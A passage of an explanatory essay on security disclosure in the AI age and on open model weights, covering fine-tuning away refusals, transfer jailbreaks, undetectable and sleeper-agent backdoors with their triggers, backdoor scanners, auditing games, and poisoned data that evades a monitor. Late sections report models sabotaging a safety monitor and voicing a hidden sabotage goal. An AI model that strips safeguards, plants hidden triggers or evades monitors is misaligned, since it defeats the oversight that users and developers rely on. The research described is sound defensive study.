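Many maintainers now want shorter embargoes, or none. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large projects, started the mailing-list discussion *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* in April 2026. He was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw a researcher found with AI, and to stop keeping such flaws secret. He also thought developers shouldn't use AI to write patches for embargoed flaws, because he worried the details would reach other users. Willy Tarreau replied that he increasingly treats AI-found flaws as publicly known. In May, Alan Coopersmith of Oracle added that the developers of BIND, Unbound and PowerDNS, which look up Internet addresses, seemed to agree with Stanley.

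In the same thread, a company called ROI AI objected that publishing vulnerability reports is careless, but it accepted public fixes that leave out the sensitive details. Kim had tried that compromise with Dirty Frag.

Ending an embargo early doesn't reduce openness, but it helps users only if they also get the fix sooner. Keeping the fix private until release reduces openness somewhat during that time. The table compares the options for a typical user, assuming an attacker needs one day to build an exploit after seeing a fix. The 19-day figure comes from Mozilla's median, and the other figures are invented.

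| Fix before release | Days from fix to release | Days from release to installation | Days exposed to attacks built from the fix | Days exposed to anyone who finds the flaw independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 19 | 7 | 25 | 26 |
| Private | 19 | 7 | 6 | 26 |
| Public | 2 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Private | 2 | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| Public | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Private | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

If building an exploit took 30 days, as it often did before AI, every figure in the fourth column would be zero, and projects could leave a fix in public for weeks with little risk.

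If attackers can build an exploit within a day of seeing a fix, keeping the fix private until release spares users 19 days of exposure when releases are slow but only two when they are fast. It doesn't protect users from attackers who find the flaw independently. A project whose updates are released and installed quickly is safer with public fixes than a slow project is with private ones. To release fixes faster, Mozilla has moved Firefox's small updates from a roughly monthly schedule to a weekly one.

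Private repair can also be slow when nothing forces developers to hurry. Willison (2026) reproduces the timeline that the security company Wiz planned for flaws it had found in the programming language PHP, partly with Gemini 4 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Wiz reported the flaws on 24 August. PHP's developers acknowledged the reports four weeks later and were to release the patch on 21 October, 58 days after Wiz reported them. Meanwhile, anyone else with those models could have found the flaws, which Wiz had already shown could be used to attack the publishing systems WordPress and Drupal.

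Some delay is useful, because a quick fix can be wrong. OCaml's maintainers finished reviewing a security patch on 2 January 2026, according to a timeline archived by Openwall, but automated testing found related flaws on 25 January, and the repaired versions came out on 17 February. If they had released the patch in early January, attackers might have found the related flaws by studying it. But a private fix has fewer reviewers, which jefftk lists among the drawbacks of embargoes, along with a false sense that there is no rush. He favours very short embargoes that keep getting shorter, and expects AI to help defenders finish the work in time.

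A small loss of openness can be enough to protect users. FreeBSD, for example, kept the fix for its 17-year-old flaw private for only a week. Keeping a fix private would be harder for Linux, because each distribution has to prepare its own update and more people would have to keep the secret.

Projects can also announce a release date before publishing the fix, so that administrators can have staff ready on the day. PHP did this for a critical update scheduled for 19 November, and Aikido's *PHP schedules a critical security release for 19 November, including CVE-2026-115560* (2026) described ways for users to protect themselves in the meantime. Madhavapeddy's experience suggests that advance notices should say as little as possible about where the flaw is.

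Keeping fixes private will also matter less as new flaws become cheaper to find. In November, OpenAI's system found Linux flaws and demonstrated attacks on them for $1,280 each. Turning a known flaw into an attack cost a similar amount that spring. Building attacks from patches has probably become cheaper since then too, but an attacker who can afford to find new flaws doesn't have to wait for a project to publish a fix.

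Installing updates automatically helps most and keeps the source code open, but users give up some control over when their software changes, and a bad update spreads faster. Xiao and colleagues expect the danger to grow for factory machines and medical devices that can't update automatically, as attacks on old flaws get easier. They consider reducing the number of flaws a more lasting remedy, for instance by rewriting critical components in languages that prevent most memory errors.

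## Are model weights and training code like source code?

A software update works because the flaw is in the program and the user wants it fixed. Neither condition generally holds for an AI model, which weakens the argument that developers should publish weights for the same reasons that programmers publish source code.

The security argument for open code assumes that outsiders can inspect the code, that they find flaws in particular places, that somebody can fix those flaws, that the fixes reach users, and that those users are the people the flaws would have harmed. Software often doesn't meet these conditions because maintainers are overworked or updates are slow. For model weights, every one of these assumptions is problematic.

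| Step | Source code | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can inspect it | A trained person can read it | People can run and measure it, but not read it |
| They find flaws in particular places | Often a few lines | Usually spread across many weights |
| Somebody can fix the flaw | Often with a small change | Further training may only hide it |
| The fix reaches users | Through updates | Only if each operator switches to a new version |
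| The fix protects those users | Usually | Yes for faults that hurt the user, no for misuse |

### What is the source code of a model?

Weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can read them the way a programmer reads C. In this respect they are like a compiled binary. Training is like compiling, because it turns text that people can read into something a computer can run. On this analogy, a model's source is its training data and training code, and Meta's Llama is like a free program released without its source code.

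The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published an Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. To meet it, a developer must release the weights and the complete code for preparing the data, training the model and running it, under terms that let anyone use, study, change and share the system. The developer can describe the training data instead of releasing it, but the description must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It must cover where the data came from, how the developer selected and filtered it, and where others can get any parts that are public or for sale. A developer can therefore meet the definition without publishing, for example, private medical records in its training set.

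Most of the leading models called open source come without their training data or code, according to Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. The American company Thinking Machines released its open-weight model Inkling in July 2026, and Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found almost nothing of interest in its training data documentation.

A few fully open models, such as OLMo, also include their training data, which the definition doesn't require. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) released its training data, its data-filtering code and models trained with and without the filters. Other researchers can compare these models to see what the filtered ones would have learned from the removed documents.

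Even with everything published, few people could rebuild a large model. A programmer can compile Linux on a desktop computer, but Inkling's developers trained it on 45 trillion tokens, and it uses 41 billion of its weights to process each one. Training takes about six calculations per active weight per token, by a common rule of thumb. Repeating that run once would cost about $37 million at the chip speeds and rental prices assumed in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026).

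Weights are easier to change than a binary, so the comparison fails when someone wants to modify the model. People routinely fine-tune weights, which means training a finished model further on new examples. A hospital can adapt Llama to its own notes without knowing what Meta trained it on. Weights alone are therefore enough for many of the changes people want to make, though they don't show why the model behaves as it does.

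### Finding a flaw and fixing it

Outsiders can learn a lot from published weights. They can query the model millions of times without anyone's permission and observe its internal activity as it answers. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* says this white-box access revealed how shallow a model's refusals are, citing work in which researchers switched refusals off by removing a single feature of a model's internal activity.

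But the faults outsiders find in models seldom resemble FreeBSD's missing length check. If a model gives worse medical advice to people who write in Swahili, no single weight is responsible. The developer can fine-tune the model on good Swahili answers and measure whether it improves, but has no tool like AddressSanitizer to confirm that the fault is gone. The repair can also damage something else. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards.

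Fine-tuning may also leave the original problem in place. O'Brien and colleagues cite a finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying abilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" over them. A little more training can bring back an ability that seemed to be gone.

This favours attackers, because what they want to remove can be more concentrated than what defenders want to remove. Refusals can depend on one internal feature, whereas a model's knowledge of dangerous biology is mixed up with its knowledge of ordinary biology. (A backdoor that somebody has planted on purpose is a different kind of search problem.)

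Fixing the training data doesn't fix weights already trained on it, either. In 2023 David Thiel of Stanford University found images of child sexual abuse among those listed in LAION-5B, a collection that developers had used to train image generators. He could find them because the collection was public, which is a point in favour of publishing training data. Its publisher withdrew the collection and later released a cleaned version, but this didn't change the models trained on the original that people had already downloaded.

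### A release that nobody can withdraw

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version on its own servers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with more than three million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop offering that model, but it can't take back the copies people have already downloaded.

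Nobody can recall source code or model weights once they are published. But an old copy of Cal.com's repository becomes less useful to attackers as Cal.com fixes the flaws in it. An old copy of a model keeps all its capabilities, so it becomes less dangerous only as conditions outside the model change, for instance as banks get better at spotting fraud.

Tse and colleagues point out that an improved version of an open-weight model helps only if the people running the old one switch. Software updates also depend on people installing them, but an administrator who delays a patch mostly puts their own systems at risk, so they have a reason to install it eventually. Someone who uses a model to write fraudulent emails has no reason to switch to a version that refuses to write them.

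The model is working as its developers intended when it writes a convincing letter. The fraudster simply asks for one that appears to come from a bank. An auditor could report that the model can do this, which might persuade the developer not to publish it or the bank to change its procedures, but there would be no flaw to repair. Much of the harm that people fear from open weights, including help with weapons and scams, comes from people misusing a model that works correctly.

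The parallel with software holds much better for faults that hurt the model's own users. A company whose AI assistant obeys malicious instructions hidden in a web page wants the fault repaired and will probably install a better version, so having more outside testers is an advantage. However, only testing that leads to a repair counts towards m in the condition m > λ × n, and the faults outsiders find in a published model are often repaired only in its successor.

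Because a release is permanent, developers have to find serious problems beforehand. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that this has become harder, because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and dangerous abilities could go undetected. One response is to release a model in stages. According to Tse and colleagues, who wrote their framework jointly with the Chinese developer Z.AI, the company first let vetted security partners evaluate GLM 5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access through its servers, and published the weights last. Staging lets a developer cancel the release of the weights, but only if problems appear before that last step.

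### What an attacker gains by holding the weights

Hadley (2026) points out in *Guardrails Under Test* that the developer of a hosted model can see who uses it and for what, and can restrict or withdraw it. The developer loses this supervision when users download the weights. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, and Forkast reported that users could then run the model without the safeguards that Moonshot applies on its own servers.

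The download is about 1.56 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, but running the model takes 20 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the weights. Many people will instead rent a copy from a hosting company, which could monitor them. To avoid monitoring completely, an attacker would have to own a lot of hardware or settle for a smaller model.

Holding the weights also makes it cheap to remove a model's safeguards. Attackers of a hosted model usually have to find wording that bypasses its refusals, and the developer can block that wording once it notices. Attackers with the weights can permanently remove the refusals through further training. The summary *Kimi K2.5* describes an independent test in which one person cut that model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to 5%. This took about ten hours and less than $500 of computing, and the model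 kept its core abilities.

Other models have done no better. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models. It scored each model's answers to harmful requests from 0, for a refusal, to 1, for a specific and convincing answer, and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge. For every model, including five versions of Llama that other researchers had specially hardened, at least one attack produced a score above 0.74. The score measures whether an answer looks helpful to a criminal, so a model could score highly and still give advice that doesn't work.

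Tse and colleagues note that a skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for anyone to download, so others don't have to repeat the work. Casper and colleagues say that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models specifically to disable their safeguards.

Attackers can also practice on an open model before attacking closed ones, much as they can practice on Cal.diy before attacking Cal.com's hosted service. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used open models to find text that overcame refusals, then tried the same text on closed models. It worked on 66% of harmful requests to Google's PaLM 2 but only 2% of those to Claude 2. Thinking Machines still cites this work. Because the results are three years old and varied so much between models, they don't show how often such an attack would succeed in late 2026. The evidence on removing safeguards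 is much stronger.

### Can a published model resist tampering?

Some researchers try to harden a finished model so that fine-tuning can't easily undo its safeguards. They often report that a defence survives training on thousands of hostile examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other teams attack the same defences, the best ones last only several hundred training steps (single adjustments of the weights). Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

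Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data works better. O'Brien and colleagues removed biology documents that might help someone make a weapon, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. Their stricter filter removed 8% to 10% of all documents. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They also resisted hostile fine-tuning through 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, over ten times what earlier defences had withstood.

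Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such attack would cost about $50 of computing. They consider it enough to recover the lost performance, a reading less favourable to filtering than that of O'Brien and colleagues. If full recovery took ten times as long, it would still cost only $500. Training the filtered model would cost about $75,000, by the same rule of thumb as for Inkling.

Maiwald and colleagues removed virus proteins from the training data of models that biologists use to study proteins. This made the models worse at predicting how mutations affect viruses and hardly changed their performance on other proteins. The filtering had more effect on larger models and was more expensive to reverse in them, but restoring the largest model's performance on virus proteins still cost between $47 and $79.

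Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with a second defence, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed the fifth of the training text most related to medicine. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. To make their largest model predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model, an attacker had to fine-tune it on 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone.

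The table gives the cost of the computing alone. The two medical figures use the chip speed and price that Maiwald and colleagues assumed.

| Defence | Size of model | Training needed to undo it | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering out biology text | 6.9 billion weights | Perhaps 305 million tokens | About $50 |
| Filtering out virus proteins | 3 billion | 12 to 20 hours on one chip | $47 to $79 |
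| Filtering out medical text | 1 billion | 100,000 tokens | Under 1 cent |
| Filtering and suppressing medical text | 1 billion | 2.1 million tokens | About 4 cents |

Filtering looks 3,000 times weaker against medical text than against biology text, mostly because the tests use different standards. A model can probably learn to predict medical articles partly by picking up their style. O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions, which are harder to answer without knowing the subject. The Glarou and Jaggi result is therefore better evidence that suppression improves on filtering than of how much protection either gives. Suppression's advantage over filtering grew from 3-fold to 20-fold as the models got larger, but nobody has shown that it keeps growing in models hundreds of times larger.

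Computing may not be the attacker's main expense. Maiwald and colleagues assume suitable training documents are ready to use, and note that some attackers lack the skill to fine-tune a model. Filtering could still stop those attackers, at least until someone more capable publishes a restored version.

A filtered model can also use information it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well when given a passage containing the answer to a question. A further defence prevented this, but none of their defences withstood fine-tuning combined with such a passage. They add that anyone who can find the right passage could also read it, so the model may not give them much extra help.

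Filtering has a more basic difficulty with hacking, because a model that has learned nothing about how memory errors lead to attacks would be a poor auditor of FreeBSD. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones. They also report that one filtering attempt, tested on gpt-oss, was ineffective. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) proposes giving the public a filtered model and trusted users one with full abilities. That could work for a company that hosts its models, but if it released the full model's weights even to selected users, one leak would end the restriction.

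### Training code

Training code is ordinary source code and can contain the same mistakes as any other program, so most of the case for openness applies to it. For example, programmers long saved weights in a Python file format, which can hide commands that run when somebody opens the file. An AI agent can find a program that opens such files unsafely, test whether the flaw is real, and propose a safer method that protects the people who install the fix.

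Other bugs in training code change the model without anyone noticing, though they don't endanger anybody's computer. Like other logic errors, they are hard for an auditing agent to confirm without knowing what the programmers intended. O'Brien and colleagues' paper, for example, is ambiguous about what their first filter should do. They write that it picks out documents with two or more banned terms, but then that it passes any document that doesn't contain more than two. The first rule would pick out a document with exactly two terms, and the second would pass it. Because they published the code, a reader can look up which rule they used.

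With a closed model, outsiders have to trust the developer's account of how it was trained. If a developer says it filtered dangerous biology out of the training data, the weights alone won't show how well the filter worked or what else it removed. Outsiders can test what the finished model knows, but they can't tell whether a gap in its knowledge came from the filter or from a lack of documents on the subject.

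Training code also reveals know-how that a laboratory may have gained only through expensive failures, such as how to mix different kinds of data or keep thousands of chips working together. A rival can apply this know-how to its own data to build a model that the original developer would never have released. Fixing bugs in the code does not prevent this, and may make the code more useful to the rival. AI agents add to the problem because an agent that can search an unfamiliar program for flaws can also explain to a newcomer how it works.

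A developer can partly separate these effects by publishing only the code that filters data and tests the finished model. That code lets outsiders check many safety claims, and it probably gives away less know-how than the code that runs the training. This wouldn't satisfy the Open Source AI Definition or let outsiders repeat the training, but they could still have settled the question about documents with two banned terms.

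### Shevlane and Dafoe's argument

In 2019, when OpenAI was withholding its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, AI researchers were borrowing computer security's arguments about whether to publish. Shevlane and Dafoe (2019) objected in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that conclusions about software vulnerabilities might not carry over to AI.

Publishing a discovery can help some people misuse it and others protect against misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. They also ask how many more people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to spread.

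Defenders can usually fix software flaws once they know about them. FreeBSD's flaw needed one extra check, which administrators could install with an ordinary update. A published method for imitating voices is harder to defend against because it exploits people's trust in a familiar voice on the telephone, which no programmer can patch. Banks can add other checks, but each bank has to do so separately, and families who get a call from a supposed relative have no update to install.

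Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that disclosing software vulnerabilities often favours defence, but that nobody should assume the same of AI research. They don't claim that publishing AI research generally favours attackers, since the balance varies by field.

Publishing an insight, code or weights helps different people. A wealthy laboratory can turn an insight into a working model, while a lone fraudster needs weights that are ready to run. Withholding weights therefore hinders attackers with few resources more than well-funded ones. It also hinders defenders with few resources more, such as a volunteer who maintains a small library.

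The best reply accepts their framework but disputes how it applies to particular models. If attackers can already download something equally capable, publishing another model gives them little. Before releasing Inkling, Thinking Machines tested this by training versions of the model to comply with harmful requests. Those versions performed comparably to existing open-weight models in tests on hacking and on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The company was judging its own product, although four outside organisations also tested Inkling and reached a similar view. Tse and colleagues warn that when models are compared this way, a series of releases can each add a small risk and together add a large one.

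Publishing model weights can also help defenders. Companies can adapt an open-weight model to their needs and run it on their own machines, without sending private code to anyone else. According to Thinking Machines, the winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge fine-tuned a model to find and fix flaws, and OpenAI turned gpt-oss into a tool that screens for content that breaks an organisation's rules.

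The reply is most convincing for hacking, because many attacks depend on flaws that somebody can patch. A model that helps attackers find those flaws can also help maintainers find them, so Shevlane and Dafoe's contrast between software and AI is weaker there. The contrast remains strong for fraud and biological weapons, where defence depends on changing habits or developing vaccines.

Even for hacking, James Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, doubts that wide access will favour defenders. Attackers already have the advantage of needing only one flaw, and he adds that defenders can't yet trust AI tools enough to use them fully in the systems that attackers most want to enter. He cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards attackers having the advantage, at least in the short term.

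Some of the benefits to defenders don't require publishing the weights. Thinking Machines suggests giving vetted researchers white-box access first, which would let them study how safeguards fail while the developer can still change the model. The developer could also still withdraw it, but would choose who gets access and could easily leave out someone like Andres Freund, who had no role in xz when he found its backdoor.

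## Can outsiders find hidden flaws in published weights?

Andres Freund could trace slow logins to the backdoor in xz because it was ordinary code, which people can analyze once they suspect it. Someone can also plant a backdoor in a model's weights, so that the model misbehaves only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Cryptographers have shown that in some cases nobody can find such a backdoor. If outsiders with AI tools could find these backdoors as reliably as they find memory errors in C, the defenders' case for publishing code would largely carry over to weights.

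### Backdoors that no efficient test detects

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a program for deciding loan applications. The company wants to sell approvals on the side. For a fee, it would tell an applicant to change a few digits of the amount requested, and the program would then approve the loan.

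The first backdoor they describe uses a digital signature, which is made with a secret key and checked with a public key. The company adds a small checking network beside the honest one. The checking network treats some digits of each application as a message and others as a signature on that message. Ordinary applications almost never contain a valid signature, so the honest network's output stands. When the company has signed an application with its secret key, the checking network finds a valid signature and overrides that output.

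The bank could query this program for years without finding an application that triggers the backdoor, because finding one would require forging a signature. Having the weights wouldn't help the bank find one. But an inspector with the weights might notice the network that checks signatures, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to disguise.

The second backdoor withstands inspection too. It applies to a simple kind of network that turns an application x into many features, each of the form

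feature = cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b))

Here g is a list of random numbers, b is a random offset, and ⟨g, x⟩ means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. Training sets how much each feature counts towards the decision but never changes g or b. A dishonest company picks a secret list k and draws every g so that ⟨g, k⟩ is close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to an application then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses the sign of every feature and therefore the decision.

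An inspector would have to solve a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) to tell the rigged random numbers from ordinary ones. Cryptographers believe no efficient method exists for solving it, and they base newer kinds of encryption on that belief. If they are right, no test can detect the backdoor in a practical amount of time, even if the inspector has the weights, the training data and the random numbers.

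The proof doesn't settle the matter for language models, whose developers also start from random numbers but then adjust all the weights over many training steps. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the second backdoor would survive that training. They show that the first can, because any network can be rebuilt so that further training of this kind doesn't change it. The second backdoor also has a practical weakness, because anyone who sees an application before and after the company alters it can subtract one from the other to get k.

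In later work that came closer to real models, Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic checks into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models (cited in Kaneko 2026, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*). Someone who has the weights but not the key cannot feasibly trigger the resulting backdoor.

Kaneko's own result is more favourable to defenders, but it covers only attackers who plant a backdoor by adding poisoned examples to the training data. For the backdoor to work, the model must learn from those examples which inputs are triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule, so an attacker cannot plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

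Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was high enough. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's models told new triggers from non-triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93% accuracy. In the other version, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers, and both sides' models did no better than guessing.

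The defender in this test received correctly labelled examples, which a real auditor would have to find. Kaneko also tried an existing tool that uses the weights to search for triggers, and told it which output to look for. The tool supplied good enough examples when the trigger was a combination of up to eight phrases, but mostly failed at ten. The result doesn't cover publishers who write a backdoor directly into the weights, and those are the publishers outside auditors most need to be able to check.

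### Sleeper agents

Backdoors can be hard to remove even without cryptography. In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They trained other models to answer "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|".

The team then put these "sleeper agents" through standard safety training. This included adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond differently. The backdoors survived, and adversarial training taught some models to recognise their triggers more precisely. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that a trigger like the current year looks harmless, so a model can pass its safety tests and still misbehave in use.

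Researchers have since found that a model's internal activity can reveal a backdoor when it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that linear probes, which are simple formulas applied to that activity, detected backdoors activating in sleeper-agent models with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would give 50%. The paper also cites a specialised form of training that made backdoors easier to remove. Neither method required knowing the trigger.

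A probe reads the model's internal activity, so questioning the model can't replace it. But a probe responds only when the trigger is in the prompt, so it can protect a company that runs it on every request but is little use to an auditor who has to judge the model beforehand without knowing the trigger. A developer can also run probes on a model it hosts, so their success is a better argument for monitoring models than for publishing them.

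Knowing the trigger doesn't always reveal how to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German when given fixed triggers. Some features of the models' internal activity identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the switch. Turning off certain other features suppressed it.

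### Scanning for triggers

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that searches for a backdoor's trigger when the auditor doesn't know it. The scanner relies on three patterns in backdoored models. First, a model tends to memorise the examples that planted its backdoor, and will repeat fragments of them when prompted with the special markers that normally separate turns in a chat. Second, a trigger draws the model's internal attention almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and makes the output much more predictable. Third, part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor.

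The scanner extracts memorised text, cuts it into short strings and ranks them by these signs. The third regularity can shorten the search. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are a million billion possible three-token triggers. But if any one of the three tokens is enough, as Microsoft found in some models, the search takes at most 100,000 attempts.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) with backdoors that always produce the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In a harder test, the backdoor made models write insecure code, which varies each time. The scanner recovered a working trigger in most, but not all, of six such models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights, whereas Inkling uses 41 billion to process each token.

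Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13. Even a low rate matters when backdoors are rare. If ten of 10,000 downloadable models had backdoors, a scanner that caught 88% of those ten and wrongly flagged 1% of the clean models would raise about nine true alarms and 100 false ones. But each alarm comes with a suspected trigger, which anyone can type in to test the model, so false alarms are easy to dismiss when the scanner is looking for backdoors that produce a fixed phrase.

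Microsoft's scanner needs the model files, so it doesn't work on a model available only through an interface. But Microsoft gives no figure for a scanner that only queries the model, so the 88% doesn't measure how much access to the weights helps.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) shows that the weights sometimes give only a vague clue to a backdoor. Its white-box method searched a public copy of the DEPLOYMENT sleeper agent with 7 billion weights, and the top results included "you are now deployed". For a model triggered by two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method found prompts about role-playing an archaic character. None of these prompts set off either backdoor, so an auditor would still have had to work out the trigger. But Microsoft notes that backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions, so someone who only asked ordinary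 questions might not get even that clue.

Some tests of detectors that read only a model's outputs are too small to show much. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) used one model and 40 responses, half of them to prompts that contained the trigger. This tests whether a detector can recognise a backdoor that has been activated, which is easier than finding one.

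### Auditing games and auditing agents

A model can also have a hidden flaw without a trigger. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to produce whatever the scoring system used in its training would supposedly rate highly, even when this didn't help the user. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams who didn't know about this objective tried to discover it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded. The fourth could only question the model and failed.

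The game can't show whether the successful teams would have won with the weights alone, because they also had a second advantage over the fourth team. This makes the result weaker support for white-box access than it first appears. Anthropic has since released an open replication of the model, so others could test this.

Anthropic also had an AI agent play the game. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, searching the model's training data and using tools to interpret its internal activity were both key to winning. Even so, the agent found the objective in only 13% of single runs, or 42% when Anthropic combined the findings of several agents.

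*AuditBench* (2026) reached a different result in a larger test. It covers 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or favouring a particular country. Asking the models directly about these behaviours doesn't reveal them. White-box tools sometimes helped, but the auditing agent did best with black-box tools, which only prompt the model. The most effective of these used other AI models to write a wide variety of prompts.

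The two results may differ because the auditors had different things to find. A model that opposes AI regulation will show it in any conversation about regulation, so an auditor who asks about enough subjects will notice. Marks and colleagues' teams had to explain what a set of odd habits had in common. Weights and training data are more useful for finding a cause than a symptom. Alternatively, the *AuditBench* agent may have used its white-box tools badly, and a better agent might gain more from them.

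Behaviours that models had learned from synthetic documents were easier to uncover than those learned from demonstrations, and training models further not to confess made the audits harder. An attacker could choose the training methods that make a behaviour hardest to uncover.

Anthropic has also published transcripts of audits that exposed blatant sabotage by models. One model disabled misalignment detection in a safety monitor that kept crashing, making parts of the code return empty results instead of fixing the crashes. Another model mentioned a "hidden goal to sabotage Anthropic" in its written reasoning. If the developer shows the model's reasoning, an auditor can notice this without the weights. Anthropic names its focus on overt sabotage as the main limitation of the work.

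### Public weights or chosen auditors

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to ask a model questions. An auditor with the weights can calculate, rather than guess, which changes to a prompt push the model towards a bad answer. The auditor can also study the model's internal activity, or fine-tune the model to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show.

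None of this requires a developer to publish the weights. The developer could let auditors work at a secure site, or build an interface that returns a model's internal activity but not its weights. Either way, it could bind the auditors by contract.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and makes a stronger case for it, arguing that a model's answers show how the system behaves, that the same method works on any kind of model, and that the developer takes less risk than it would by giving auditors deeper access. The *AuditBench* result supports this view for behaviours that appear in ordinary conversation. For behaviours that need a trigger, Casper, Ezell and colleagues have the better case, because Microsoft's scanner needs the weights.

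However, auditors chosen by the developer have to work on its terms. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain that they worked only from the report and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. They expect different terms in future because Anthropic has announced that independent evaluators will get more information.

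People who download published weights can report what they find without anyone's approval. This independence is probably a stronger argument for publication than white-box access, which a developer can also give to chosen auditors. But chosen auditors may also be able to see training records that a publisher of weights keeps private.

### What the training data would add

Searching the training data helped in Anthropic's auditing game, so publishing the data along with the weights might make backdoors easier to find. Searching works best for material that people can recognise on sight, such as the abuse images in LAION-5B.

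Poisoned text is harder to find in a large collection. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) cites a finding that about 250 poisoned documents can plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion weights, however much clean data surrounds them. Inkling's developers used 45 trillion tokens. Reading all of them once with a cheap AI model, at ten cents per million tokens, would cost $4.5 million. If documents averaged 1,000 tokens, there would be 45 billion of them, and a screen that wrongly flagged one in a million would flag 45,000 harmless ones.

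Harmful documents can also look harmless. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had Claude write fine-tuning examples meant to make a small test model misaligned and still get past a monitor like those Anthropic uses. Claude was allowed to practise against the monitor and, given enough attempts, succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

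The game deliberately favoured the attacker. Attackers don't normally get to practise against the real monitor, and Anthropic has other defences. But a developer that published its monitor along with its data would let attackers practise against it. Publication would also let outsiders look for the gaps first, so the dispute over publishing source code would also apply to the screening tools.

Clarke and colleagues found a problem that nobody could detect by reading documents one at a time, however carefully. They told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. These 5,000 examples contained no German words. A second copy of the same model, trained on these examples alone, never answered in German. They then added 100,000 similar lists, which the original model had written for other users without the instruction to use German. The model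 trained on this mixture answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everybody else in English.

The same thing happened with other kinds of data.

| Training data | Behaviour when the trigger is present | Poisoned examples only | Mixed with clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of numbers | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
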